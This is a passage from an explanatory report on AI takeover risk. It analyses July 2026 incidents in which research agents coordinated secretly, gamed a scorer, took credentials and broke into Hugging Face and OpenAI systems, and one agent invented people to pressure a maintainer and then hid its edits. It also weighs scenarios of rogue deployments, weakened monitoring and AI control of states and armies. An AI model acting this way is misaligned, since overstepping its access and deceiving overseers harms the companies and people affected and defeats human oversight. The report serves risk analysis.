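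They also had only six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits, and could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Their seven agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, or the later break-in at OpenAI itself. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, considers that break-in even more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face.

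The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' motives look better than they were. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from the report, but the investigators wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledged that some of their judgement calls in drafting reflected a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

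The messages establish the scale and main purpose of the cooperation fairly well, but it is much less certain how common each motive was or whether any agent had a more sinister one.

### Goals that passed between agents

The incident supports the first step of the argument, that AI systems can develop goals their makers did not intend. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting things that might be useful to the group. One noted that its task had been an exploit challenge but it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Another agent, with a large computing budget, sent hundreds of assignments to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

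Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. To learn how the scorer behaved, the group needed members to run experiments that would probably end their runs or make their tasks unwinnable. One agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to sacrifice itself. It agreed, reasoning that its prospects were already close to nothing. Another tried to delay, and a fellow agent pressed it to keep its promise because the results would save hundreds of others.

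OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began with training in which agents worked together on a shared task. If so, it is a case of goal misgeneralisation. Helping other agents was right in training, and the model kept doing it where each agent was supposed to work alone.

Other cases look more like confusion about who was in charge. One agent paused because its instructions did not cover attacking a real company. A second agent then posted that the first could go ahead, and gave it a six-minute deadline. The first agent had not acquired a new final goal, but it treated the post as authorisation even though the second agent had no right to give it orders.

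The group's particular aims came from text that agents read, as did most of the cheating in Vaid's experiments on teams of agents. But the tendency to form such a group seems to come from the model's weights. Agents in training had already created a message board in May. OpenAI wiped it in early July when it rebuilt the system involved, and within days of the tests restarting, agents had made at least two new ones. The agent that started the main board did not know the other existed.

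Training may also have taught the model to cheat. During a training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the limits of tools, was becoming more common. Training then reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July. This fits the expected pattern of reward misspecification, and it happened during a leading company's ordinary research.

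None of this shows that self-development makes such faults worse. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack programs, not to build a successor, and their weights stayed fixed during the tests. The incident shows that an AI's goals can differ from what its developers intended even before AI takes over the work of developing AI.

### Access as an all-purpose means

The second step is the prediction that agents with different goals will seek the same few means. In July, agents with hundreds of different tasks came to seek the same things: access, credentials and information. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them, but hoped to find something useful and share it. One reasoned that gaining "generic" capabilities could benefit its peers. This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but it tests the prediction over a narrow range, since all these agents were trying to get a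 passing score on the same benchmark.

The earlier calculation of when an attempt is worth the risk helps explain why the impossible tasks mattered so much. An agent that could not pass by following the rules had little to lose by cheating. OpenAI is now training models with scoring that rewards them for stopping safely, asking for clarification or reporting that a task is broken, which gives an honest agent something to gain.

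Other behaviour fits the theory less well. Self-preservation is the first goal on Bostrom's list, yet some agents let their own runs end so that others could learn something. Bostrom did expect software to care less about any one copy if other copies pursue the same goal, and most of these agents ran on the same model. One of them had nearly used up its budget when it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help agents with different tasks after its own run ended.

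The agents also made little effort to keep what they had gained. The one that handed out hundreds of assignments appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face after a search found no link to the programs it wanted to replace. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent considered creating new credentials but decided to wait, and another told the board that the old ones no longer worked. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people. When they tampered with records of their work, their stated aim was to fool the scorer. Agents that valued power for its own sake would have had more reason to hide from the people who could take it away.

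The break-in at OpenAI is harder to interpret. A developer's research cluster is a more worrying target than a store of datasets, because agents that controlled one could influence later models. OpenAI describes how far the agents got but not why they wanted access, and Wijk and colleagues were not allowed to look into it. They did find that agents had gained administrator access to a different internal OpenAI system by 13 July, but could not tell whether the agents had used it.

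### Refusals and production instructions

Some agents declined to take part in the attack, including one that called it clearly unethical. A few tried to stop others from moving private data. When an agent asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

Such scruples rarely changed what the agents did. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase quickly joined the attack, and agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task. One acknowledged this but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. No agent alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered it. Some of them thought that reporting the problem was not their job or saw no way to do so.

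In Carlsmith's terms, the agents had inhibitions, but these were too weak or too narrow. The agents that refused to deceive a dataset's owner were breaking into a company at the time, so their inhibition against deception did little to prevent the break-in.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. This is OpenAI's most reassuring finding, because a strong drive for access should not weaken so easily. The result resembles the shutdown experiments in which clearer wording ended most of the resistance.

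OpenAI gives the size of this reduction but not the rates behind it. A hundredfold cut may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold cut in the 700 attackers would leave seven, and it took only one agent to start the board. Companies also remove these protections when they test how dangerous a model could be, as OpenAI had done here. OpenAI found that its system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

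### Whether the agents went rogue

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, denied that the system had run amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Scientific American, adding that it had basically cheated. The essay *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* similarly argues that ExploitGym systems are built to get around restrictions and hack into servers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness.

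This reading is right about the final goal, which for most agents remained a test score. It fits less well with the agents' instructions, which were to use only the specified flaw and included a warning that any other approach would fail. Agents themselves wrote that their users had not authorised an attack on Hugging Face.

In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said the system was rogue in the sense that it did something its developers clearly did not intend, but that it had not developed malicious goals of its own. After the investigators had published their findings, Glyn Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, called the word “rogue” an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues.

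Cotra drew the most alarming conclusion. Compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, because the agents' motives and achievements were both much more serious. The figure is a personal impression, since nobody can measure that distance. In any such takeover, Cotra expects AIs to gain control of an AI company before they gain control of governments and armies.

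Woodward judges the agents by their goals, while Cotra judges them by what they would and could do to achieve those goals. Like Omohundro's chess robot, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did harm while pursuing a harmless goal. Cotra's comparison is therefore more relevant to whether an agent with an ordinary goal might do serious harm.

But an agent trying to satisfy a scorer, in a run that would end within days, had no use for control of a ministry. Hobbhahn's description fits the evidence on motive best. Whether the incident was halfway to anything more serious depends on whether later systems pursue longer-term goals as persistently as these agents pursued a short-term one.

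### A second case, in a government test

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that, in one of its tests, agents trying to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network had acted against real people. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent hacking, so no agent had to escape from anything. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

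Nearly all of these actions came from Claude Mythos 5, which went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it judged that several cases had come close to causing harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's behaviour severe.

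AISI concluded that the agent had acted to complete its task and that its deception was a by-product. As at OpenAI, the agent misbehaved partly because its task seemed impossible. In some runs, faulty instructions had led it to believe wrongly that it could not succeed within the rules. But it also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed. One agent publicly offered to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

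The agent may have thought that the people were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in repeat tests the model often reasoned this way, but on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. A model's belief that it is in a test may therefore sometimes be an excuse for misbehaviour rather than the cause of it. The researchers recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

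In another case the same summer, during a security test of an Anthropic research model, an agent that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 real ones and broke into a company's system, according to the AI Incident Database. It reportedly stopped when it recognised that the system was real. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, compared the reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* and identified common behaviours, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources.

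All of these tests, however, asked models to hack, and at least two ran with safeguards reduced, so they are poor evidence of how often an agent doing office work would behave this way. Moody describes a case that may be closer to ordinary conditions, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks. Some impersonated one of the wiki's administrators. OpenAI reportedly knew about this for months before it became public.

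### The wider record and long-term power

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a broader collection covering the months before July, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR took 18 from its own capability tests and 24 from public documents, and companies anonymously supplied the other two. METR left out experiments designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the collection complements the studies that gave models a reason to resist shutdown.

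In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs. These counts don't show how often such incidents happen, because METR chose the most interesting cases of cheating from its own tests. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic, which may only mean that Anthropic published more detail. An AI model graded how serious each case was.

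METR's conclusion from this evidence bears directly on the second step. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that agents routinely overreached or deceived people to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR was "not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power". METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. Its statement is therefore stronger evidence than an outsider's would be, although it could not cover incidents that the companies had missed or not disclosed.

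The July incidents came after that statement and weaken it somewhat. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for a group over several days and gathered access before they knew how they would use it. That is closer to seeking power than cheating on a single test is. But the reasons Wijk and colleagues recorded were ultimately about a score or helping other agents, and none was about lasting control.

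To learn more about such motives, METR has since proposed that independent researchers be able to run the models involved in serious incidents, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for its causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Researchers could then give the same model tasks with nothing to cheat on and see whether it still collected credentials. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to try this with the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI quarantined the model's weights after the incident and told the investigators that even its own researchers could not run it.

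## Scenarios for AI control of governments and armed forces

Nobody has recorded an AI system trying to take control of a real government or army, so researchers can't study how such attempts turn out. Analysts instead write scenarios, which are chains of events that start from something familiar and end in a takeover. If each step could follow from the one before, the scenario shows that a takeover is possible, though not how likely it is. Readers can also identify which step they doubt.

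Added detail can make a story seem more likely, but each added step can only lower its probability. If a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has about a 17% chance of happening. But the story may describe only one of several routes to power. If an AI had three independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 14%. Critics of takeover scenarios tend to emphasise the number of steps, while defenders emphasise the number of routes.

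### From one company to a state

Ajeya Cotra published one such chain in August 2026, after helping to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. It starts inside an AI company and reaches governments only near the end:

1. Agents keep copies of themselves running on the company's computers without the staff knowing. Cotra calls this a rogue deployment.
2. The agents weaken the security and monitoring that might expose them. They also bring newer, more capable models into the group and try to make those models serve it.
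3. Staff hand over more and more work to AI, until the group in effect runs the company and the development of future models.
4. Governments and militaries come to depend fully on the company's systems.
5. The group uses that dependence to seize "hard power", meaning armed force.

Self-development matters most in the second step. If AI writes the training code for the next model, a hidden group of agents could shape that model, which could then help shape the one after it.

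Parts of the first two steps have precedents. In July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and in experiments some models gave false labels to influence what later models would learn. Cotra expects leading agents to be able to set up a rogue deployment by about February 2027, but that forecast covers only the first step.

Staying hidden is harder than getting in, because a rogue deployment would have to avoid the kind of monitoring that exposed the July agents until it had finished the remaining steps. Cotra thinks those agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people rather than the scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another, though the cases investigators saw were small and fairly obvious tests.

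The fourth step needs its own argument, because a government could decline to depend on AI. Cotra argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need it to find and patch flaws as fast as other AI systems discover them. Auditors may need it to catch automated fraud, and police may need drones if criminals' drones can hunt down anyone anywhere. Eventually every country's military would depend on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run militaries.

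This reasoning is most convincing for software, where attacks can happen faster than people can respond. It explains why a state would use AI, but not why it would use one system for everything. A state could buy from several companies and keep some weapons that people operate by hand. Depending on a system also doesn't put that system in control, just as a hospital's electricity supplier doesn't run the hospital. An AI system that a state depends on could take control only if it had aims of its own, or served someone else's, and enough of its copies acted together.

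Cotra thinks that using several companies' AI systems to check one another would be harder if AI greatly accelerated AI research. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another. If research ran ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the current pace, and rivals' systems might be too weak to keep the leader's in check. People might then have to rely entirely on the leader's AI, such as Claude, to protect them from that same AI.

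### Rival systems that make a deal

*AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, gives competition between states a larger role. A misaligned AI at a fictional American company builds a successor to serve its own aims. The US government keeps giving AI more responsibility because it fears falling behind China. In one of the scenario's two endings, the American and Chinese systems then cooperate against both governments.

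Cotra cites this ending as a reason not to rely on rival militaries' AI systems to restrain each other. Two misaligned systems with different goals could still cooperate, much as two thieves who want different things can agree to rob the same house. But each would have to trust the other to keep the agreement, and either might do better by exposing the other to its human opponents.

In the same ending, a system called Consensus-1 goes much further than controlling a state. It kills all humans by 2030 because they are in the way of its plan to cover prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, objects in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) that such stories contain tens of thousands of words on computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. Kaveh thinks their writers treat the world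 like a chessboard, on which the smarter player always finds a way to win. In reality, hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and people would notice the preparations. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* similarly criticises such scenarios for neglecting practical difficulties.

Kaveh's objection is weaker against a takeover of one state. A system that controlled a government would already have the country's factories, power stations and workers, so it wouldn't need to build a civilisation first. It would still need some way to make soldiers obey or to do without them.

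### What armed forces use AI for now

US policy is to use AI much more heavily in war. The White House's AI Action Plan urges the armed forces to adopt it aggressively, and a strategy by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, calls for an "AI-first" force. The armed forces' use of AI lags behind these plans, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Most of the systems in use help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics.

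The leading example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which US forces used in their 2026 war with Iran. Steckler cites an official who said that image-recognition software raised the number of targets processed each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. War on the Rocks also reports that US forces made about 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. This is far below 5,000, so the supply of targets was probably no longer the main limit on the bombing.

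Such speed makes human approval less meaningful. At 5,000 targets a day, a new one arrives about every 17 seconds. With 50 officers on duty at all times, each would have about 14 minutes per target. With five, each would have less than a minute and a half. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by an advocacy group, warns that supervision then becomes rubber-stamping, because people trust automated advice and have too little time to question it. If people approved everything an AI system proposed, the system would have much of a commander's power.

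AI can also influence military action without controlling a weapon. In spring 2026, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Staff had used AI to help produce the report (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). US forces nearly intercepted and boarded the ship because of it (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

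Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to pay attention to this real danger. But the two concerns overlap. Although the false report looks like an ordinary error, a misaligned system that wrote commanders' reports could mislead them on purpose.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was about who decides how the military uses AI. Anthropic wanted to prohibit the use of Claude for mass surveillance within the United States and for fully autonomous lethal strikes. The Pentagon rejected these limits and imposed severe penalties on the company, as The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* recounts. OpenAI then signed a defence contract that it said contained the same safeguards. But Steckler writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed without the guardrails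 Anthropic had demanded, and that both faced criticism and resignations.

The dispute partly supports both sides of the debate about takeover. Anthropic had been the only company with a language model on the military's classified networks, and US commanders used Claude in the Iran war despite the quarrel. A large military had therefore come to rely on one supplier within a few years. But the Pentagon fought hard to stop anyone else from limiting its decisions. Officials who wouldn't accept a company's veto would hardly accept one from an AI system, so Cotra's chain depends on officials not realising they had lost control.

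Weapons that choose and attack targets on their own remain rare. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) reports that AI is already part of many drones, uncrewed boats and systems for coordinating battles. But in the war in Ukraine, every uncrewed system still needs at least one human pilot, Steckler reports, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. AI mostly helps with the last part of the flight. A guidance module that costs about $300 can keep a drone heading for the target its pilot chose, even if jamming cuts the link between them. AI-assisted navigation has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

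The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials have considerable room to decide what is appropriate, so they could allow much more autonomy without abandoning the rule.

### Taking over existing weapons

An AI that wanted to seize armed force would need a way to defeat or deter an army. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, identifies three routes, which an AI might combine. It could take control of a military's weapons, build its own, or get commanders not to fight back. Steckler doesn't consider any single obstacle insurmountable, but argues that an AI would have to overcome many, which would take long enough for people to become more alert to the danger.

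Most existing weapons are useless to an intruder on a computer network. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and its equipment is generally guarded, offline and operated by people. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

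For this route to work, the military would first have to replace much of that equipment with systems that AI can operate, and the military has been slow to change. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. The Army took twelve years to revise its fitness test. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by the deadline it had delivered only hundreds.

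Steckler's Carnegie report groups the causes of delay under eight headings: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight. For example, the best object-recognition models that fit on a drone perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions. In 2024, the captain of a US warship fighting the Houthis postponed an AI software update because of doubts about using the system in combat. War on the Rocks warns that without more staff, infrastructure and clear policy, AI will stay limited to the few offices that adopted it early.

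These barriers could fall quickly in a crisis. The Carnegie report concludes that total war with a rival such as China would lower most of them. Ukraine cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Some barriers have weakened even without such a war. In 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74%.

Steckler cites a post on the forum LessWrong, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, as a summary of the view he opposes. In the most common version of that view, the military builds AI-enabled weapons and hands control of them to the AI, so the AI doesn't need to capture offline equipment such as old helicopters. The objection about time still applies, because people with conventional weapons can fight the robots until robots make up a decisive share of the force.

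That share could be smaller than it seems if a few systems direct many weapons. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) explains how this could happen. In a human army, each level turns a broad order into narrower ones for the level below, and officers can question, delay or refuse an order that is plainly unlawful. An autonomous drone that replaces a pilot does none of this. If another AI system then directs a whole swarm of drones, the lowest human in the chain of command is one level higher still. In the extreme case, one person commands a fully automated force, and anyone who corrupts the top of the chain controls the whole force.

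Suppose that a takeover requires at least 60 of an army's 100 units to follow an illegitimate order, and that each unit has a 30% chance of doing so. If the units decide independently, the takeover has less than one chance in 100 million of succeeding. If copies of one model with the same fault run all 100 units, they all decide alike, and the chance is 30%. Dividing the units equally among ten independently built models would reduce the chance to about 5%, because at least six models would have to follow the order. Real soldiers influence one another, and models from different companies have similar training, so the actual differences between these chances would be smaller.

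Torges expects armed forces to automate command even though this concentrates control, because a country whose enemy has done so may feel forced to match it. He proposes safeguards adapted from nuclear command: cryptographic checks to confirm that an order is genuine, a rule that more than one party must agree to commit the force, and limits on how much of the force any one system can reach, to contain a failure.

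An early failure might also lead commanders to reduce their use of AI. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because its operators didn't understand its automated functions. After the second incident the military effectively took the system offline, according to CNAS (2026), another think tank. A fatal error is hard to miss, but an AI that hides its aims might work perfectly until it controlled enough of the force. For this reason, CNAS treats such an AI as a new kind of insider threat that needs different tests.

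### Building new weapons

An AI could avoid the military's slow procurement by making its own weapons in automated factories or by persuading people to make them. It would then face the same shortages as human manufacturers. The US drone industry depends on China for batteries and rare earths. One manufacturer told Steckler that drones cost about 100 times as much to build in the United States because US rules limit Chinese parts in weapons. Some electronic parts for motors come from only two or three suppliers and take a long time to arrive. An AI that wanted hundreds of thousands of drones would have to place large orders for such parts and explain why it needed them.

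But a small producer can sometimes move fast. SpektreWorks, an American company that may have as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to build a cheap attack drone. US forces were using the drone in combat less than a year later. SpektreWorks could work openly because it had a government customer, and it copied an Iranian design instead of starting from nothing. A group of agents that already ran an AI company might also be able to work openly, by turning the company into a defence contractor.

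Defenders of takeover scenarios often assume that AI will be far better than people at solving such problems. Cotra considers it plausible that a company with sole use of a vast superintelligent workforce could rapidly develop weapons that threatened the US military. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on AI analyst Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, makes the stronger claim that such systems could defeat the world's combined forces if they attacked. Karnofsky deliberately leaves aside whether they would want to attack.

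The disagreement is therefore partly about whether takeover would be easy, in Carlsmith's sense. A system strong enough to make takeover easy could probably get around a shortage of batteries. One that was only somewhat better than people at research and planning would have to wait for deliveries, and each month would give inspectors another chance to find it.

### Getting commanders to stand down

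The third route needs the least hardware. Steckler describes how an AI could use threats, extortion or persuasion to get leaders to order their forces not to fight, or could gain control of something like the nuclear arsenal and make resistance seem too risky. Models sometimes tried blackmail in the experiments, which were set in a fictional office, but that doesn't show it would work on a president surrounded by advisers, police and rivals.

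An order to stand down also has to pass through the chain of command. A blackmailed general can give the order, but colonels may ask why, and other generals may object. The independence that Torges describes protects against such orders, but this protection weakens as AI replaces people in the chain. Nuclear weapons have further safeguards because states have long worried that a few people could misuse them or that someone could forge an order.

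An AI that summarised intelligence for a defence ministry might not need an explicit surrender, because it could leave out signs of its own activity or send forces after an imaginary threat, as the false report about the Chinese ship almost did. It would need only a few officials to act on false information for a limited time, and the obstacles that protect tanks and helicopters do little to prevent that.

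However, deceiving officials for a week is not a takeover as defined here, because people could regain control once they discovered the deception. To make its control permanent, the AI would have to use that week to secure weapons, factories or loyal supporters, and it would face the same obstacles as on the first two routes.

Steckler's argument that a sudden military takeover is unlikely is therefore strong for the next few years, when people will still operate most weapons. It is weaker over a longer period, because it relies on military habits that war or competition could change. As Taylor warns, an AI could also make a harmful attempt despite the obstacles to success. Steckler considers poorly controlled military AI a large threat already, even without a takeover. He wants safety advocates to concentrate on that threat, partly because many of the measures against it would also reduce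 the risk of takeover.

### When people use AI to seize power

Two other accounts also end with most people losing control of the state, but neither needs an AI that seeks power for itself.

| Account | Who ends up in control | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's chain | Agents that first took over an AI company | Pursues its own aims in secret |
| *AI 2027*, in the ending described above | AI systems of rival states, acting together | Pursues its own aims while the states compete |
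| AI-enabled coup | One person or a small group | Obeys that person or group |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody in particular | Does the work people give it |

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines the third account. It starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. A coup leader needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the country, and any of them may refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this protection against coups in three ways.

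Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. A president might, for example, insist that military robots give presidential orders priority over the law. AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve one party while working for another. And a few people could gain sole access to AI far better than humans at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to build enough power to stage a coup.

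In a post introducing their work, Davidson and colleagues point out that such a coup would unfold much like an AI takeover, except for whom the AI serves. They consider coups about as important as AI takeover but much more neglected.

Secret loyalty has the most in common with Cotra's chain. A chief executive could tell the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive, and those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors. A hidden group of agents would do much the same for itself in Cotra's second step. An audit that found a concealed loyalty would be useful in either case, even if the auditors couldn't tell at first whom the model was loyal to.

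A hidden group of AI agents might avoid the government resistance that a human plotter would face. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a forum post (nonplus, 2026), argues that the leader of an AI company would have to get past the government, which could see the company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. The post therefore treats heads of government as the larger danger. If agents secretly ran the company, officials could still notice its growing power, but they might not know that its human managers had lost control.

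Some defences conflict. Designing military robots to refuse unlawful orders makes a coup harder, but it also means that people can't always control the robots. Torges finds that commanders have good reason to support protections against hackers and misaligned AI, because these keep commanders in charge. But commanders often resist the checks on their own orders that would stop a coup.

Cotra suggests limiting excessive corporate power by requiring companies to sell access to any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would need to check that they complied. Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. That would protect against a misaligned model too, as the example of the 100 units shows.

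A human coup carried out using AI could also lead to an AI takeover. Most people would oppose the coup, so its leader would struggle to find people to supervise the AI and would have to trust it. If the AI were misaligned, it would have little reason to hand power back to the leader once it had disarmed everyone else.

### Losing control without a seizure of power

People could lose influence over the state without any AI or person setting out to take it, a scenario that Jan Kulveit and colleagues called gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. As AI does more of this work, governments need people less and have less reason to listen to them. Some governments funded by oil revenue already largely ignore their citizens, though Norway shows that this isn't inevitable.

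The handover could consist of many sensible decisions. For example, a welfare office might start using an AI that never lies or disobeys to draft decisions on benefits, with a civil servant checking each one. If the drafts are good, the office might check one in ten, then one in a hundred, and stop training people to do the work. Twenty years later, ministers could still order a return to human decisions, but nobody would know how to make them.

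AI's unreliability hinders both this process and sudden takeovers. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, points out that today's agents are impressive but make too many mistakes to carry out long, complicated plans reliably. Waymo made its driverless taxis reliable by starting in a part of suburban Phoenix with new, regular roads and sunny weather. Organisations may likewise make AI reliable by rebuilding their work around what it does well. Skorburg worries more about that rebuilding than about an AI rebellion.

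An AI system can pass every test for power-seeking and still replace the people whose cooperation a government needs. It would be more useful to check whether officials can still overrule AI advice, do essential work without AI and change suppliers. Laws and elections could keep governments answerable to citizens even if AI did most of the work, but people would have to protect those institutions before they lost the influence to do so.

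Growing government reliance on AI fits both this account and the fourth step of Cotra's chain, so figures on how much work a ministry has handed over can't show which of the two is happening. From the outside, a ministry run by obedient AI would look much like one run by AI that was waiting for a chance to seize power, at least until someone gave an order that the AI had a reason to refuse.

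## Expert estimates of the probability

Every published probability of an AI takeover is a judgement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate one. Some people reach their figure by splitting the question into steps, while others estimate it directly.

### Multiplying the premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the results. The forecasting company Good Judgment later had superforecasters do the same. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitical questions. Carlsmith compares the two sets of answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

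| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, based on six premises. He would have added a percentage point or two for cases that do not fit all six. He gave the alignment difficulty premise a probability of only 40%, partly because faking good behaviour requires a particular pattern of incentives and developers will be looking for it. He also gave the disempowerment premise 40%, because people might still regain control after misaligned systems had done more than $1 trillion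 of damage, his threshold for the power-seeking premise.

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In a note added in May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving a reason. Treating the first two premises as certain would alone raise the original total to 9.9%.

A reader persuaded by Thorstad might instead lower the probability that alignment is difficult from 40% to 10%, which reduces the overall estimate to 1.3%. The power-seeking premise also relies on instrumental convergence, and cutting its probability by the same factor brings the estimate down to 0.3%. Disagreement about that one theory can therefore change the estimate sixteenfold.

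Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree up to the power-seeking row, where their estimates are 14% and 10%. They differ mainly on whether the damage would grow until all of humanity had lost power, and on whether that would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith considers the second question largely one of ethics.

Neither set of answers includes a figure for an AI gaining control of a single state. The table gives rough limits, assuming that seizing a state would always do more than $1 trillion of damage and that disempowering humanity would always involve seizing states. The chance of an AI seizing a state by 2070 would then be between 5.4% and 14% on Carlsmith's numbers, and between 0.5% and 10% on the superforecasters'.

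Carlsmith counted the superforecasters' lower figures as some evidence against his own view, but he moved only a little towards them. Their written arguments did not persuade him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future.

### Whether splitting the question distorts the answer

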